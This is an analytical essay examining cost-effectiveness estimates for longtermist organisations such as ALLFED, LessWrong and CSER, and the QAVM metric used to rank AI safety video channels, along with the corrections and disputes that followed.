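Denkenberger replied in the comments that the cost of preparation did not include building food factories, because countries would convert paper mills and similar plants after the catastrophe. He added that the 3% to 50% was a share of the loss, not of humanity's whole future. If a war has a 10% chance of happening and would destroy 10% of the future's value, preventing half of that loss gains 0.5 percentage points. Sempere acknowledged this mistake and raised his range to between 0% and 15% in the spreadsheet, but left the published post, including the 50% figure, as it was. He also said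 that his figure might have to be two to ten times lower for the cheaper programme ALLFED had in mind, which would move the estimate in the opposite direction. He said the first correction changed his estimates slightly, but gave no new percentages to replace the published ones.

Denkenberger was right about cost, because a $50 billion programme is a different project from the one he proposed. The argument about effectiveness is harder to settle. Sempere doubted that $100 million spent in 1980 on preparing for a pandemic or financial crisis at some unknown date in the next hundred years could have made COVID-19 or the 2008 crash more than 10% better. He argued that plans get ignored and that institutions forget them. Denkenberger replied that governments had already spent billions on preparing for pandemics, while he could find nobody preparing to feed whole populations through several years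 without harvests, so the first dollars spent on that should achieve more. He conceded that there were many ways to fail and wanted to spend part of the money on briefing new officials as staff changed. Neither had any evidence from a comparable programme, and their ranges mostly reflect how much they trust institutions to remember a plan.

### The peer-reviewed version

The journal article appeared in February 2022, eight months after Sempere's review. ALLFED's confidence had gone up.

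| Version | Next dollar | Hundred-millionth dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Denkenberger, 2018 | about 95% | about 60% |
| Sandberg's inputs, 2018 | about 100% | about 80% |
| Sempere's inputs, 2021 | about 50% | 15%, which he did not endorse |
| Survey model, 2022 | about 98% | about 84% |
| Sandberg's model, 2022 | about 99% | about 93% |

The paper's estimate of the chance of nuclear war is more cautious than the earlier one. In 2018, a commenter had objected that the range went up to 7% a year, which would mean a war every 14 years. The paper adjusts the estimate for 47 years without such a war, and its range goes up to about 2%. It also leaves out deliberate attacks and wars involving China, to avoid overclaiming. The same commenter had asked about research that disputes nuclear winter. Denkenberger replied that he had put the chance of near-total crop failure after a full-scale nuclear war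 at around 20%, or about half if the attackers aimed for maximum casualties. The model has no separate input for the chance of crop failure, so survey respondents had to allow for it when they estimated how much the foods would help.

Sempere had thought the estimated share of the loss that preparation prevents was much too high, but it went up, from an average of 17% to 30% for nuclear war. The authors report that their conclusion fails only if three to five of the most important inputs are at the pessimistic ends of their ranges at once. That test uses the authors' own ranges, and Sempere's cost figure was far outside them.

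Some of the paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. In the survey model, both ends of its range for the benefit per dollar spent on food are 100 to 200 times higher than those for AI safety, yet the paper reports that the average dollar spent on food does only 20 times as much good. A few extreme draws can distort an average, and the authors trust their percentages more than these ratios. The text also puts the value of the next dollar at five times the average, but the table and the assumption about diminishing returns both imply about twenty times.

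Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey had a low response rate, included four ALLFED affiliates and used questions worded in a way that presumed the foods would help. They expect these weaknesses to favour their own cause, and add that uncertainty about the far future significantly reduces their overall confidence. ALLFED's website leaves out this caution. Its summary of the paper reports "a confidence of at least 84%" and concludes that the foods should be a top priority. The 84% is a result from one model, and the researchers' own doubts about that model mean that it can't be a minimum.

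Sempere had wanted independent experts to judge ALLFED. The closest thing to that came from The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. It chose the paper as its first case and published reports by three named experts, which david_reinstein (2023) announced in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*. The authors published a reply the same year. However, the experts evaluated a paper, and Sempere's remaining doubt was whether ALLFED could carry out its plans competently and at a reasonable cost.

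### How many researchers is LessWrong worth?

LessWrong had made no estimate of its own, so Sempere made one. He took 100 votes on posts as roughly equal to two weeks of a researcher's time. Users cast about 40,000 votes on posts in 2020, equivalent to 800 researcher-weeks, or about 17 researcher-years. He concluded that the site, which had about six staff, produced substantially more than one researcher's worth of work per employee.

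He said he used the graphs behind this to check his intuition, not to form it. He thought the key uncertainty was whether people would have published the same posts elsewhere. The share of posts that would have been published anyway and the exchange rate are both guesses, and changing them changes the answer a good deal.

| Researcher time per 100 votes | All posts due to LessWrong | Half due to LessWrong | A quarter due to LessWrong |
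|---|---|---|---|
| Half a week | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| One week | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Two weeks (Sempere's rate) | 17 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| Four weeks | 33 years | 17 years | 8 years |

Six of the twelve figures exceed the six years of staff time. At Sempere's rate, the site breaks even if a little over a third of the work would not have existed without it. If all of the work depended on the site, it would still break even at a rate of about three and a half working days per 100 votes.

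Because the estimate is based on votes, it would double if the number of readers doubled and they voted at the same rate, even if no one did more research. A careful technical post that thirty people can follow also counts for less than a popular essay. The comparison with six staff leaves out most of the cost, because other employers were paying many of the writers. Sempere noted that employees of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had written about a quarter of the most highly voted posts, and that a fair comparison would have to adjust for this.

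The estimate may also be too low because votes on posts would not reflect career changes that LessWrong prompted. One commenter wrote that he got into AI safety only through the site. In 2019 he had a full-time job, young children and no obviously relevant credentials. He began posting there, got useful feedback, and was working on AI safety full time by 2021. Sempere had counted about ten new highly engaged users a year and compared their output to that of a small or medium-sized research institute. If even one or two of them a year changed careers because of the site, that could matter more than the 17 years.

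### Where the numbers gave out

For CSET, Sempere read seven testimonies to the US Congress and a congressional commission. Witnesses in two of them gave their affiliation as OpenAI or GovAI instead of CSET, and he wasn't sure how much credit CSET deserved for those. He found the testimonies thoughtful and mostly careful, which mattered because Open Philanthropy had worried, when it founded CSET with $55 million in 2019, that the centre might provoke premature regulation of AI. He could not tell whether any testimony had influenced policy. Open Philanthropy had given CSET another $8 million in early 2021, which he took as a reason to expect that CSET was still valuable. Without that second grant, he would have been fairly unsure whether CSET was a good bet compared with the alternatives.

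A donor who has to decide quickly can reasonably defer in this way. Open Philanthropy may have known things it couldn't publish, as Sempere pointed out, and a second grant after two years is some evidence about results. But a judgement that defers to Open Philanthropy can't serve as a check on it, or provide independent evidence of whether the $63 million was well spent.

For the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Sempere instead skimmed the past research of its staff and sorted them into about 5 whose work he thought aligned with longtermist priorities, 4 he was unsure about, and 14 he considered unaligned or unproductive. At most 9 of the 23, or 39%, were doing work he valued. He reported that people who read a draft called this "almost unfairly subjective". The count is also weak evidence about value per dollar. If a few researchers produce most of the field's value, the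 5 strong ones could justify the whole budget, and Sempere did not compare their output with the cost.

Sempere had labelled the CSER entry "unmitigated inside view", and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, asked what he meant. Sempere replied that CSER's leaders presumably thought their work worthwhile and knew more about it than he did, so he should probably have averaged his view with theirs, but hadn't. Kokotajlo said this seemed to apply to nearly every organisation on the list. Sempere agreed and said it had stood out for CSER because his verdict was so negative. By that account, the same caution applies to his favourable verdicts.

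For 80,000 Hours, by contrast, Sempere deferred heavily to the charity's evaluation of itself. The charity tracked the career changes it had caused and converted them into "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years". Its own review said that career changes probably captured only a minority of its value, and that most of its past impact might have come from turning effective altruism towards longtermism. The total value would be 2.5 times what the charity measured if career changes were 40% of it, and ten times if they were 10%. Sempere had found that scaling up from a measurable part in this way leads to large errors, and he did not try it here. He said he was uncertain about the value of the charity's plan to add 12 staff to its existing 19 or so.

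Countable results were not always more helpful. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which tries to make British politicians pay more attention to the long term, had 75 parliamentarians as members and spent about $40,000 in 2020, or roughly $530 per member. By its own account, it had not yet changed any government policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from technology, released a video about autonomous weapons that reached a million views on YouTube. Sempere cited the researcher Seth Baum, who said important people in international security had reacted badly to the video and that it had made it harder for its makers to reach them.

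Several replies corrected facts. Sempere had written that ALLFED did not answer his questions about its budget and staff. Denkenberger said that ALLFED had no record of the questions, and Sempere thought he had probably confused two web addresses. Sempere also had the impression that the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing futures with enormous amounts of suffering, was fairly cut off from other longtermist groups. Michael Aird, a former fellow there, listed half a dozen people who connected it with those groups, and argued that its research would also be useful to people who don't prioritize reducing suffering. Gooen welcomed such accounts but noted that people with bad experiences are less likely to post them.

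### What happened to them later

The Future of Humanity Institute was too large for Sempere to review in the time he had. It had not published an annual review he could build on, so he relied on its reputation, which he called a lagging indicator. He thought the institute had been expanding and did not seem short of money, and he suggested that failing to enlarge its small biosecurity team might be a mistake. David Manheim, a contractor who worked with the team, replied that it was already larger than its web page showed.

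Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. Sempere came close to the problem when he asked whether operations would hold the institute back and what share of donations went to the university. He also couldn't say what its staff would do with money that Oxford didn't control. But he was working from public pages, which didn't show the freeze that would lead to the closure. The freeze and closure don't make his high opinion of the institute's research wrong. GovAI, the part he singled out as particularly valuable, had become independent in 2021 and survived the closure.

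The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance was so new in 2021 that Sempere reviewed it as an example of new organisations in general. He assumed that the value of such organisations is heavy-tailed and that about two years would be enough to tell which ones were promising. The best policy would then be to fund many and stop funding most of them after two years. He thought two years of funding for the Simon Institute seemed valuable, though he wasn't very certain. The institute outlived the two years and went on to work on the international governance of AI, but its survival mostly shows that somebody kept funding it. Silicon Valley investors who follow a similar policy can look at revenue and user growth, but Sempere named no equivalent for a longtermist organisation.

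## What does a dollar buy in AI safety videos?

Video channels have something like the revenue and user growth that investors look at. YouTube publishes a video's views, shows its owner how many hours people watched, and pays the owner part of the advertising income. Marcus Abramovitch wanted to build a GiveWell for AI safety, and he began with videos because policy advice and technical research would be harder to measure. In September 2025, Abramovitch and Austin Chen published estimates of what ten channels and podcasts achieved per dollar.

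Abramovitch and Austin Chen published the estimates in Manifund's newsletter. Both help fund AI safety videos, Chen through Manifund and Abramovitch as one of its regrantors, who choose grants on its behalf. Chen wrote in the newsletter that these videos were among Manifund's most popular projects, that it might fund more of them, and that he wanted better estimates of what its money achieved. Abramovitch had already argued on Manifund's website with Michaël Trazzi, one of the creators he evaluated, who posts clips from interviews about AI on TikTok. They disagreed about whether donors could get four or five times as much impact per dollar from someone else.

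### From views to QAVMs

Abramovitch first estimated how long people had watched. His script collected the views and length of every video on a channel and multiplied them, and he assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. A 15-minute video with 100,000 views therefore comes to about 500,000 viewer-minutes. If creators sent him their viewing records, he used those instead.

He then multiplied the minutes by three weights. The audience weight is 1 for a random person in the world and rises with influence, wealth or talent. Most channels should fall between 1 and 10, but a video watched only by the US president might deserve a billion. The fidelity weight compares a minute of the video with a minute of the average AI safety video by Robert Miles, a somewhat arbitrary reference. If Abramovitch would trade two minutes of a video for one minute of Miles's, the video gets 0.5. The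 alignment weight runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to send. An evaluator who most wants viewers to pursue AI safety careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give the call to pause 0.5.

QAVM = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

If the 15-minute video has an audience weight of 4, a fidelity of 0.5 and an alignment of 1, its 500,000 minutes become 1 million QAVMs. If it cost $10,000 to make, it produced 100 QAVMs per dollar.

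The cost includes the creators' time at market rates, even if nobody paid them. For AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours, Abramovitch added $50,750 in direct spending to about $75,200 in staff time. For AI Species, he added a year of Drew Spartz's time at $100,000 to the $100,000 Spartz had spent. Public grant records showed about $3.2 million for Rational Animations, an animation studio, and Abramovitch added 10% for donors he might have missed. The studio then told him that the true figure was $4,395,132, about a quarter more than his estimate.

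Abramovitch also subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from costs. Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, had cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so he divided its minutes by $250,000, which tripled its score. If it had earned $700,000, the deduction would have multiplied its score by fifteen, and if it had earned $750,000, the score would have been undefined. He admitted that the podcast somewhat broke his formula. The deduction is also of little help to donors, because a show that nearly covers its own costs probably needs donations least.

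### The comparison with advertising

Abramovitch and Austin Chen concluded that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, or two and a half to five hours of attention. Channels that earned money and well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes did best, while long podcasts and very short clips did worse. Michael Dickens reanalysed the data in the comments and published each channel's views per dollar and two averages that combine views with minutes. The minutes in the table below are calculated from his figures, using the published 31.6 for Miles as the reference point, and should be right to within about a tenth.

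| Channel | Viewer-minutes per dollar, before weights | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 340 | 36 |
| AI Species | 330 | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 230 | 23 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 160 | 35 |
| The AI Risk Network | 130 | 8 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's podcast) | 55 | 7 |
| Robert Miles | 32 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 28 | 5 |
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 18 | 217 |
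| Doom Debates | 18 | 1 |

The range of 150 to 300 fits these unweighted minutes better than the weighted ones. Miles's weight was 12, which makes his 32 minutes about 380 QAVM. Cognitive Revolution's weight was about 2.4, judging by Trazzi's comparison of it with his own podcast, so its minutes come to about 550 QAVM. The sentence that gives the range may use the term loosely, or may predate a change in the weights.

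They compared the range with three other ways to buy attention. Paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 minutes of viewing per dollar. Promoting a video on YouTube costs about 3 cents for a 15-second view, or about 8 minutes per dollar. A 30-second advert at the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which is also about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 if an American audience is given a weight of 3.

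Adverts should be compared with the channels' unweighted figures, since an advert shown to Miles's viewers would deserve his audience weight too. On that basis all ten channels did better than adverts, from about twice as well for the worst to about forty times for the best. The price of adverts is also uncertain. Trazzi reported that advertisers paid $14.80 per thousand views on his YouTube channel, about half the assumed rate, which would raise the benchmark to roughly 17 minutes. The top five channels would still be far ahead of that, but the bottom four would be close to it.

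A view that someone chooses is probably also worth more than one that interrupts something else. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, said he would be pretty shocked if paid adverts reached equally good people, and Chen agreed that they reach less engaged ones by default. That argument favours the channels, but Trazzi pointed out that several podcasts on the list had bought some of their views. Abramovitch replied that the advertising shows up in the cost. That is fine if the minutes come from real viewing records, but not if they are the script's estimates. For an hour-long podcast, the script counts 20 minutes per view, so views bought at 3 cents each would appear to produce over 600 minutes per dollar, even if everyone left after 15 seconds.

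Mox, the venue where Chen had planned to run a fellowship for creators, used the estimates to recruit for it. On its page, Mox offered twenty people three months of paid full-time work and said that each dollar invested in AI safety videos yields about 120 viewer-minutes. That is close to the unweighted average of the ten channels, which gives Rational Animations, which cost $4.4 million, the same weight as AI in Context, which cost $126,000. The seven channels with a published cost produced about 400 million minutes for $6.5 million, or roughly 60 minutes per dollar. Beginners would probably do worse still, because the list includes only channels that people had heard of. Jamie Harris, who mentioned the estimates' use for applications to the EA Infrastructure Fund, made this point in the comments, saying that judging videos as a type of project means counting the attempts that collapsed.

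### Robert Miles, 2021 and 2025

Miles is the only video maker with published estimates from both 2021 and 2025. In his review of early LTFF grants, Sempere evaluated the $39,000 grant Miles received in April 2019. Miles's earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere assumed that the fund gave Miles a similar grant each year and estimated a cost of 7 cents per view. But two $39,000 grants for the nine videos' 963,000 total views work out to 8 cents per view, or 4 cents if there was only one grant.

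Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, and probably some advertising income, so the fund deserved only part of the credit. To allow for this, Sempere suggested something like 30 cents a view, which he still thought pretty cheap, but he gave no calculation. Adding two years of Patreon income raises the cost to only about 11 cents, and 30 cents would be right if the fund was responsible for slightly less than a quarter of the views. Sempere left out Miles's unpaid time, and he thought the views mattered less than whether they led to new researchers, donors or some wider change, which he could not measure.

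The LTFF had given Miles about $300,000 over three years. Miles had been making videos for about ten years, so Abramovitch assumed $100,000 a year, or $1 million in total. Abramovitch's script found 31.6 million viewer-minutes on Miles's channel, which gives the 32 minutes per dollar. The weight of 12 comes entirely from the audience score, because Miles's fidelity is 1 by definition and his alignment was also scored 1.

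The audience weight is based on an informal survey in which Abramovitch asked about fifty people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Abramovitch had met about 46 of the fifty at Mox or at a weekly social event, and the other four worked in the field. He acknowledged that this was a San Francisco and AI safety crowd, but argued that young technical people are the ones worth reaching and that 12 was if anything too low. Trazzi thought people named Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber. The survey suggests that Miles influenced people who went on to join the community, but it is weak evidence about the average one of his millions of viewers, which is what the weight is supposed to measure.

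Four days after publication, Miles commented under Abramovitch and Austin Chen's estimates that he had missed Abramovitch's messages. He said he had paid for his early work himself, first asked for money in about 2018, and received only about $300,000 in total, a figure he had just looked up with an AI research tool. YouTube's records showed 46.4 million minutes watched on his channel, about 50% more than the script had found, so his viewers had watched nearly half of each video rather than the assumed third. The estimate also left out his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. Running the same script on those videos gave another 97.3 million minutes, or 74.8 million without the earliest ones, which he made before anyone funded him.

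| What is counted | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | With the weight of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His channel, by script (as published) | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 380 |
| His channel, from YouTube's records | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 560 |
| His channel, from YouTube's records | 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 | 1,860 |
| Channel and Computerphile | 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 | 1,720 |
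| Channel and later Computerphile videos | 121.2 million | $300,000 | 404 | 4,850 |
| Channel and Computerphile | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,750 |

Miles concluded that the published estimate was 12.5 to 14.8 times too low, but his correction goes too far. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles gave up while he was funding himself. The published estimate divides the minutes from part of Miles's work by the cost of all ten years, while Miles divides the minutes from all his work by only what donors paid. Dividing the minutes from all the work by the whole assumed cost gives 144 minutes per dollar, about four and a half times the published estimate.

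Even that figure attributes every minute on Computerphile to Miles, although the channel had its own audience and paid its own production costs. On the other hand, a commenter called calebp noted that Miles had used some of his LTFF money for other projects, so the videos cost donors less than $300,000. Abramovitch promised to update the estimate when Miles replied, but the appendix still lists $1 million and 31.6 million minutes.

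None of these figures measures what the fund's money added. Miles made videos before anyone paid him, and might have made some of the later ones anyway. Sempere's method came closer to measuring this, because he counted only the videos made after the grant and tried to give the grant only a share of the credit. Dividing the 2025 view count by the assumed $1 million gives about 14 cents a view, which is between his 7 and 30 cents. The agreement is partly luck, since the two estimates cover different years and costs.

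### How the ranking moved

Chen wrote that the two of them were more confident about the relative rankings than about what a QAVM was worth, but within days corrections had changed the rankings too. The Future of Life Institute's podcast had ranked fourth, with 17 million views for $500,000. Trazzi pointed out that the 17 million views were for the institute's whole channel, and that about 12 million came from three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war, which probably had large budgets. The podcast had about 1 million views. Abramovitch confirmed that he had used the whole channel's figures and said he hoped to update them when the institute replied. Dividing the podcast's original score by 17 gives about 10 minutes per dollar, the lowest on the list. Viewers also watched an average of only 12% of Trazzi's own most-viewed podcasts, compared with the assumed 33%. If the institute's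 podcast is similar, its figure is between 3 and 4 minutes per dollar, less than half of what adverts would buy.

Trazzi's main complaint was about his TikTok clips. He wrote that the evaluation had underestimated their viewing time by a factor of ten and overestimated his costs, and that the correct figure was 389 QAVM per dollar instead of 18. Both numbers must be viewer-minutes before weighting, because at his published weight of 0.1, 389 QAVM per dollar would require about 31 million minutes of viewing, or around six minutes for each view of a clip that lasted at most four. In a later comment he compared the same 18 with a corrected figure of 160, and called both viewer-minutes.

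| Trazzi's TikTok clips | Cost | Viewer-minutes | Minutes per dollar | With the authors' weight (0.1) | With Trazzi's weight (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $24,000 | 0.4 million | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| Trazzi's first correction | $8,000 | 3.1 million | 389 | 39 | 389 |
| Thirteen weeks of work and viewing | $26,000 | 4.15 million | 160 | 16 | 160 |

The $8,000 covered the four weeks that Trazzi had worked under his Manifund grant, at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch refused to use that figure. Trazzi had been posting daily for thirteen weeks, since mid-June, so Abramovitch thought the cost should be $26,000. If unpaid weeks counted as free, creators could raise their scores by not paying themselves, and he had already counted unpaid time as a cost for AI Species and Doom Debates. He was right about this, and Trazzi soon accepted the $26,000. It is harder to say who was responsible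 for the mistake in the minutes. Abramovitch had asked for viewing time but received view counts, which he converted to minutes by assuming a video length and the share of each video watched. Trazzi said that the request had come on the day of publication, when he was away from his computer, and that TikTok has no easy way to add up viewing time.

With the correct minutes, the clips move from the bottom of the table to fourth or fifth, level with the institute's old figure. How much that matters depends on the weights for audience, fidelity and alignment. Abramovitch gave the clips 0.1 for fidelity, because they were mostly excerpts from other people's podcasts, and 2 for audience. Trazzi answered that most of his viewing time came from clips longer than a minute, that 61% of his viewers were over 35 and that more than half lived in rich countries. He gave himself 3 for audience, 0.75 for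 alignment and 0.9 for fidelity, then halved the fidelity weight after Nanda questioned whether anyone scrolling through TikTok pays that much attention. His combined weight was 1.0, ten times Abramovitch's.

He also objected to the 0.2 weight for his podcast, The Inside View. Cognitive Revolution, which had twelve times the weight, had republished one of his interviews, and the podcast's second most-watched video was an interview with Miles, whose own videos had sixty times the weight. Nanda agreed that 0.2 seemed unreasonable. Abramovitch replied that anyone could enter other weights in the spreadsheet, and that all the creators wanted an analysis that gave them better numbers. Both are true, but if two people can reasonably choose weights that differ tenfold, the weights can't settle an argument between two channels whose unweighted minutes differ by less.

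Which shows are on the list also matters. Chen wanted to include Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews reach heads of state and company founders. Abramovitch left him out because few of his videos are about AI safety and nobody in the survey had named him. If reach is heavy-tailed, as Chen expects, omitting one very successful show could matter more than all of these corrections.

### Is the hundredth minute worth as much as the first?

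Dickens doubted that viewer-minutes were the right unit. He suspected that the first minute someone spends on AI safety is worth far more than the hundredth, in which case the estimates are biased toward long videos. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's clips came first with 217, six times as many as the next channel. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, although the second option produces more viewer-minutes. He argued that short videos scored poorly because of the metric, and that this could not be presented as a finding.

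Abramovitch answered that he might agree about the 4 million, but would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. He thought value grew slightly less than in proportion to viewing time, but that treating it as proportional was close enough. He also asked when anyone had last acted on a one-minute video, compared with a 100-minute podcast or a book that takes 1,000 minutes to read.

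His answer gives a rough estimate of the curve. Suppose the value of a view grows as the minutes watched raised to some power *a*, where *a* = 1 means value is proportional to minutes. An hour is 30 times as long as two minutes, so 100 million two-minute views are worth as much as N million one-hour views when 30^*a* = 100/N. If he is indifferent at 4 million, *a* is 0.95, and at 6 million it is 0.83. Dickens preferred a logarithm. If a view is worth the logarithm of one plus its minutes, an hour is worth less than four times as much as two minutes, and it would take 27 million one-hour views to match the 100 million two-minute ones.

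The order of two channels reverses depending on whether they are ranked by views or by minutes watched per dollar. Using the corrected data, Trazzi's clips had about 200 views per dollar at an average of 0.8 minutes, or about 160 minutes per dollar. AI in Context had 36 views per dollar at an average of 9.5 minutes, or about 340 minutes per dollar. Only numbers within the same row can be compared.

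| How the value of a view grows with time | Trazzi's TikTok clips | AI in Context | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to minutes | 160 | 340 | AI in Context, 2.1 times |
| Minutes to the power 0.83 | 166 | 233 | AI in Context, 1.4 times |
| Logarithm | 118 | 85 | TikTok, 1.4 times |
| Not at all (every view equal) | 200 | 36 | TikTok, 5.6 times |

These figures treat every view as average in length. A proper calculation would require data on how long each person watched across all of a channel's videos, and Chen noted that creators don't have that data.

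Advertising prices are some evidence about the shape of the curve, because sponsors want viewers to act. Spartz, who suggested using them, says that views of short videos earn 10 to 100 times less than views of long ones, and that makers of short videos famously struggle to get their audience to do anything. That supports Abramovitch. But Spartz's own 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and his 10-minute video about $4, so four times the length earned less than twice as much. He attributed this to YouTube showing fewer adverts per minute in longer videos. On these prices, a one-minute clip is worth very little, but beyond about ten minutes, extra length adds much less value than the formula assumes.

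Matt Brooks defended short videos by arguing that their value lies in changing what TikTok shows the viewer next. He thought that basically nobody takes action after any single video. Someone who finishes a 30-minute podcast on AI safety is probably convinced already, while a clip may reach millions of people who have never heard of the subject. The audience weight doesn't account for this because it measures how influential viewers are, not what they already believe.

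### What AI in Context cost, by its own accounts

In December 2025, 80,000 Hours published figures for the first two long videos on AI in Context. The first retells *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly become more capable than people. The second is about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself MechaHitler.

| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
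| Total with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | about 530 | about 150 |

The first video was at about 340 minutes per dollar in September. The December figure is higher because views had roughly doubled, even though 80,000 Hours put the total cost at $160,000 instead of $126,000. A ranking made on one day therefore underrates recent videos. The share watched was 29% for the first video and 35% for the second, so Abramovitch's 33% was a good guess for this type of video, but not for podcasts or Miles's videos.

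The second video cost about 39 cents per hour of viewing, roughly three and a half times as much as the first. Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours had warned in the September comments that one big success was a poor guide to later videos. The two videos average about 18 cents an hour, but a donor considering a third should expect a cost closer to that of the second, or higher. The team had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. At that level, each hour of viewing would have cost between $20 and $68, putting AI in Context near the bottom of Abramovitch's list. The costs also leave out 80,000 Hours' newsletter, which announced the first video to 500,000 people, an audience that a new creator with the same budget would not have had.

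80,000 Hours estimated that an hour of viewing was worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach, and they watch more passively, but they are also less likely to have found the organisation some other way. On that estimate, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33 through the first video, and between $1.17 and $117 through the second. 80,000 Hours said that even at 1/300 the cost was at the lower end of what it considers worthwhile in other programmes, but didn't give figures for them. The hundredfold range for an hour of the same video is about as wide as the gap between the weights Abramovitch gave to Miles and to TikTok. Giving a range is probably the more honest way to present such a guess.

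When a reader asked what the videos were meant to achieve, Messinger replied that the team had not yet settled on a final measure and did not know how much impact it was having.

### Counting actions and changed minds

In the comments, a reader called lilly compared QAVMs to counting the bed nets a charity distributes instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Global health evaluators can estimate cases prevented from nets distributed because researchers have run trials of bed nets. The effects of videos have only scattered evidence behind them, most of it from people with something to promote.

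In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi proposed keeping the three weights but replacing the minutes with the number of successful calls to action per view. His best example was a video by Siliconversations, a small channel, that urged viewers to email their representatives with a tool from ControlAI. It led to over 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views but, according to people at both organisations, led to many fewer emails, which means fewer than one for every 700 views.

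A video that doesn't ask viewers to do anything scores zero, however many people it persuades. Trazzi conceded that the measure might be short-sighted, since some videos are the first step in a career change that takes years. He also suggested comparing creators only with others of the same type, and adding weights for neglected topics and for original work such as *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd. He gave no values for the new weights. All the weights are multiplied together, so if each new one could be off by a factor of three, the result could be up to nine times too high or too low.

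One of his own videos is hard to evaluate with any of these measures. It covered a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, and Trazzi reported 87,000 views, 2,600 hours of viewing and about $13,500 in payments to contractors, of which Manifund and a private donor covered $4,500. That is about 12 minutes per dollar before counting his own time, not much better than adverts. But a couple of weeks after the video came out, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would pause if everyone else did. In his final report, Trazzi called this the video's main impact and inferred from friends' comments that people inside the company had watched it. If he is right, the video may have been worth more than everything else on the list. He has no direct evidence, though, and the hunger strike itself was likely to prompt journalists to ask Hassabis about a pause.

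The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in newspapers and magazines, has tried to measure changed minds directly. Its founder reported in the comments that surveys had found an average lasting "conversion rate" of 22%, the share of people who changed their mind about whether AI threatens human existence after seeing one of its pieces. He estimated 1.8 million conversions in total and 254 minutes of attention per dollar, based on reading times of about one to two minutes. Those numbers imply 27 to 59 conversions per dollar, or 27 to 59 million for $1 million, which is very hard to believe. The most likely weak point is the number of readers, which comes mostly from newspapers' circulation figures. The founder admitted these may be too high, and many people who buy a newspaper never read a given article.

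Martin Percy, who makes interactive videos, asks his workshop participants at the start and end how important the AI revolution will be. The share who compare it to the evolution of humans rises from about 10% to about 40%. He argued that YouTube could support similar questions within a video, which would let evaluators measure learning on a large scale. His figures come from his own product and don't show whether the change in beliefs lasts for months after a workshop.

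A student at Berkeley asked for $14,800 on Manifund to test QAVMs against real viewers. The student planned to hold eight watch parties of ten people each and record how well they understood the videos and whether they stayed curious. Three raters would score transcripts and comments from about fifty videos, and four experts would review the rules for judging accuracy. The student would use the results to adjust the formula. People who agree to attend a screening in Berkeley are an unusual sample, and the proposal doesn't mention a comparison group or a later follow-up. The test would still be the first evidence on whether the weights reflect anything beyond the evaluator's own judgment. The project's page lists no results.

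Abramovitch planned to extend the estimates to podcasts, books, articles and open letters, and eventually to compare them with training programmes, lobbying and research. No extension to other media seems to have appeared. By the end of September 2025 he had added *Writing Doom* to the unweighted list. A commenter had estimated the film's return at about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar, assuming its $20,000 prize covered the cost.

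## What have AI safety training programmes been estimated to cost per researcher?

Two groups had already published cost figures for the training programmes that Abramovitch hoped to compare with videos. Arb Research, a consultancy, estimated in January 2024 how much AI Safety Camp spends for each researcher it adds to the field. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and runs courses and competitions, had published models of seven programmes for students and professionals in 2023. CAIS counted research years instead of people, and weighted them much as a QAVM weights minutes.

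### Eight people out of 101

Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, put the cost of AI Safety Camp at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. At the camp, teams of newcomers work on a research project for a few weeks and write up the results. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb for $10,000. Sam Holton, who led it, had no connection with the camp, but his co-author Misha Yagudin and Arb's other director, Gavin Leech, had both attended it. Yagudin, Leech and the organisers could comment on the draft. Leech was also one of the survey respondents who credited the camp with their move into AI safety, and the assessment presents him as typical of the researchers the camp produces.

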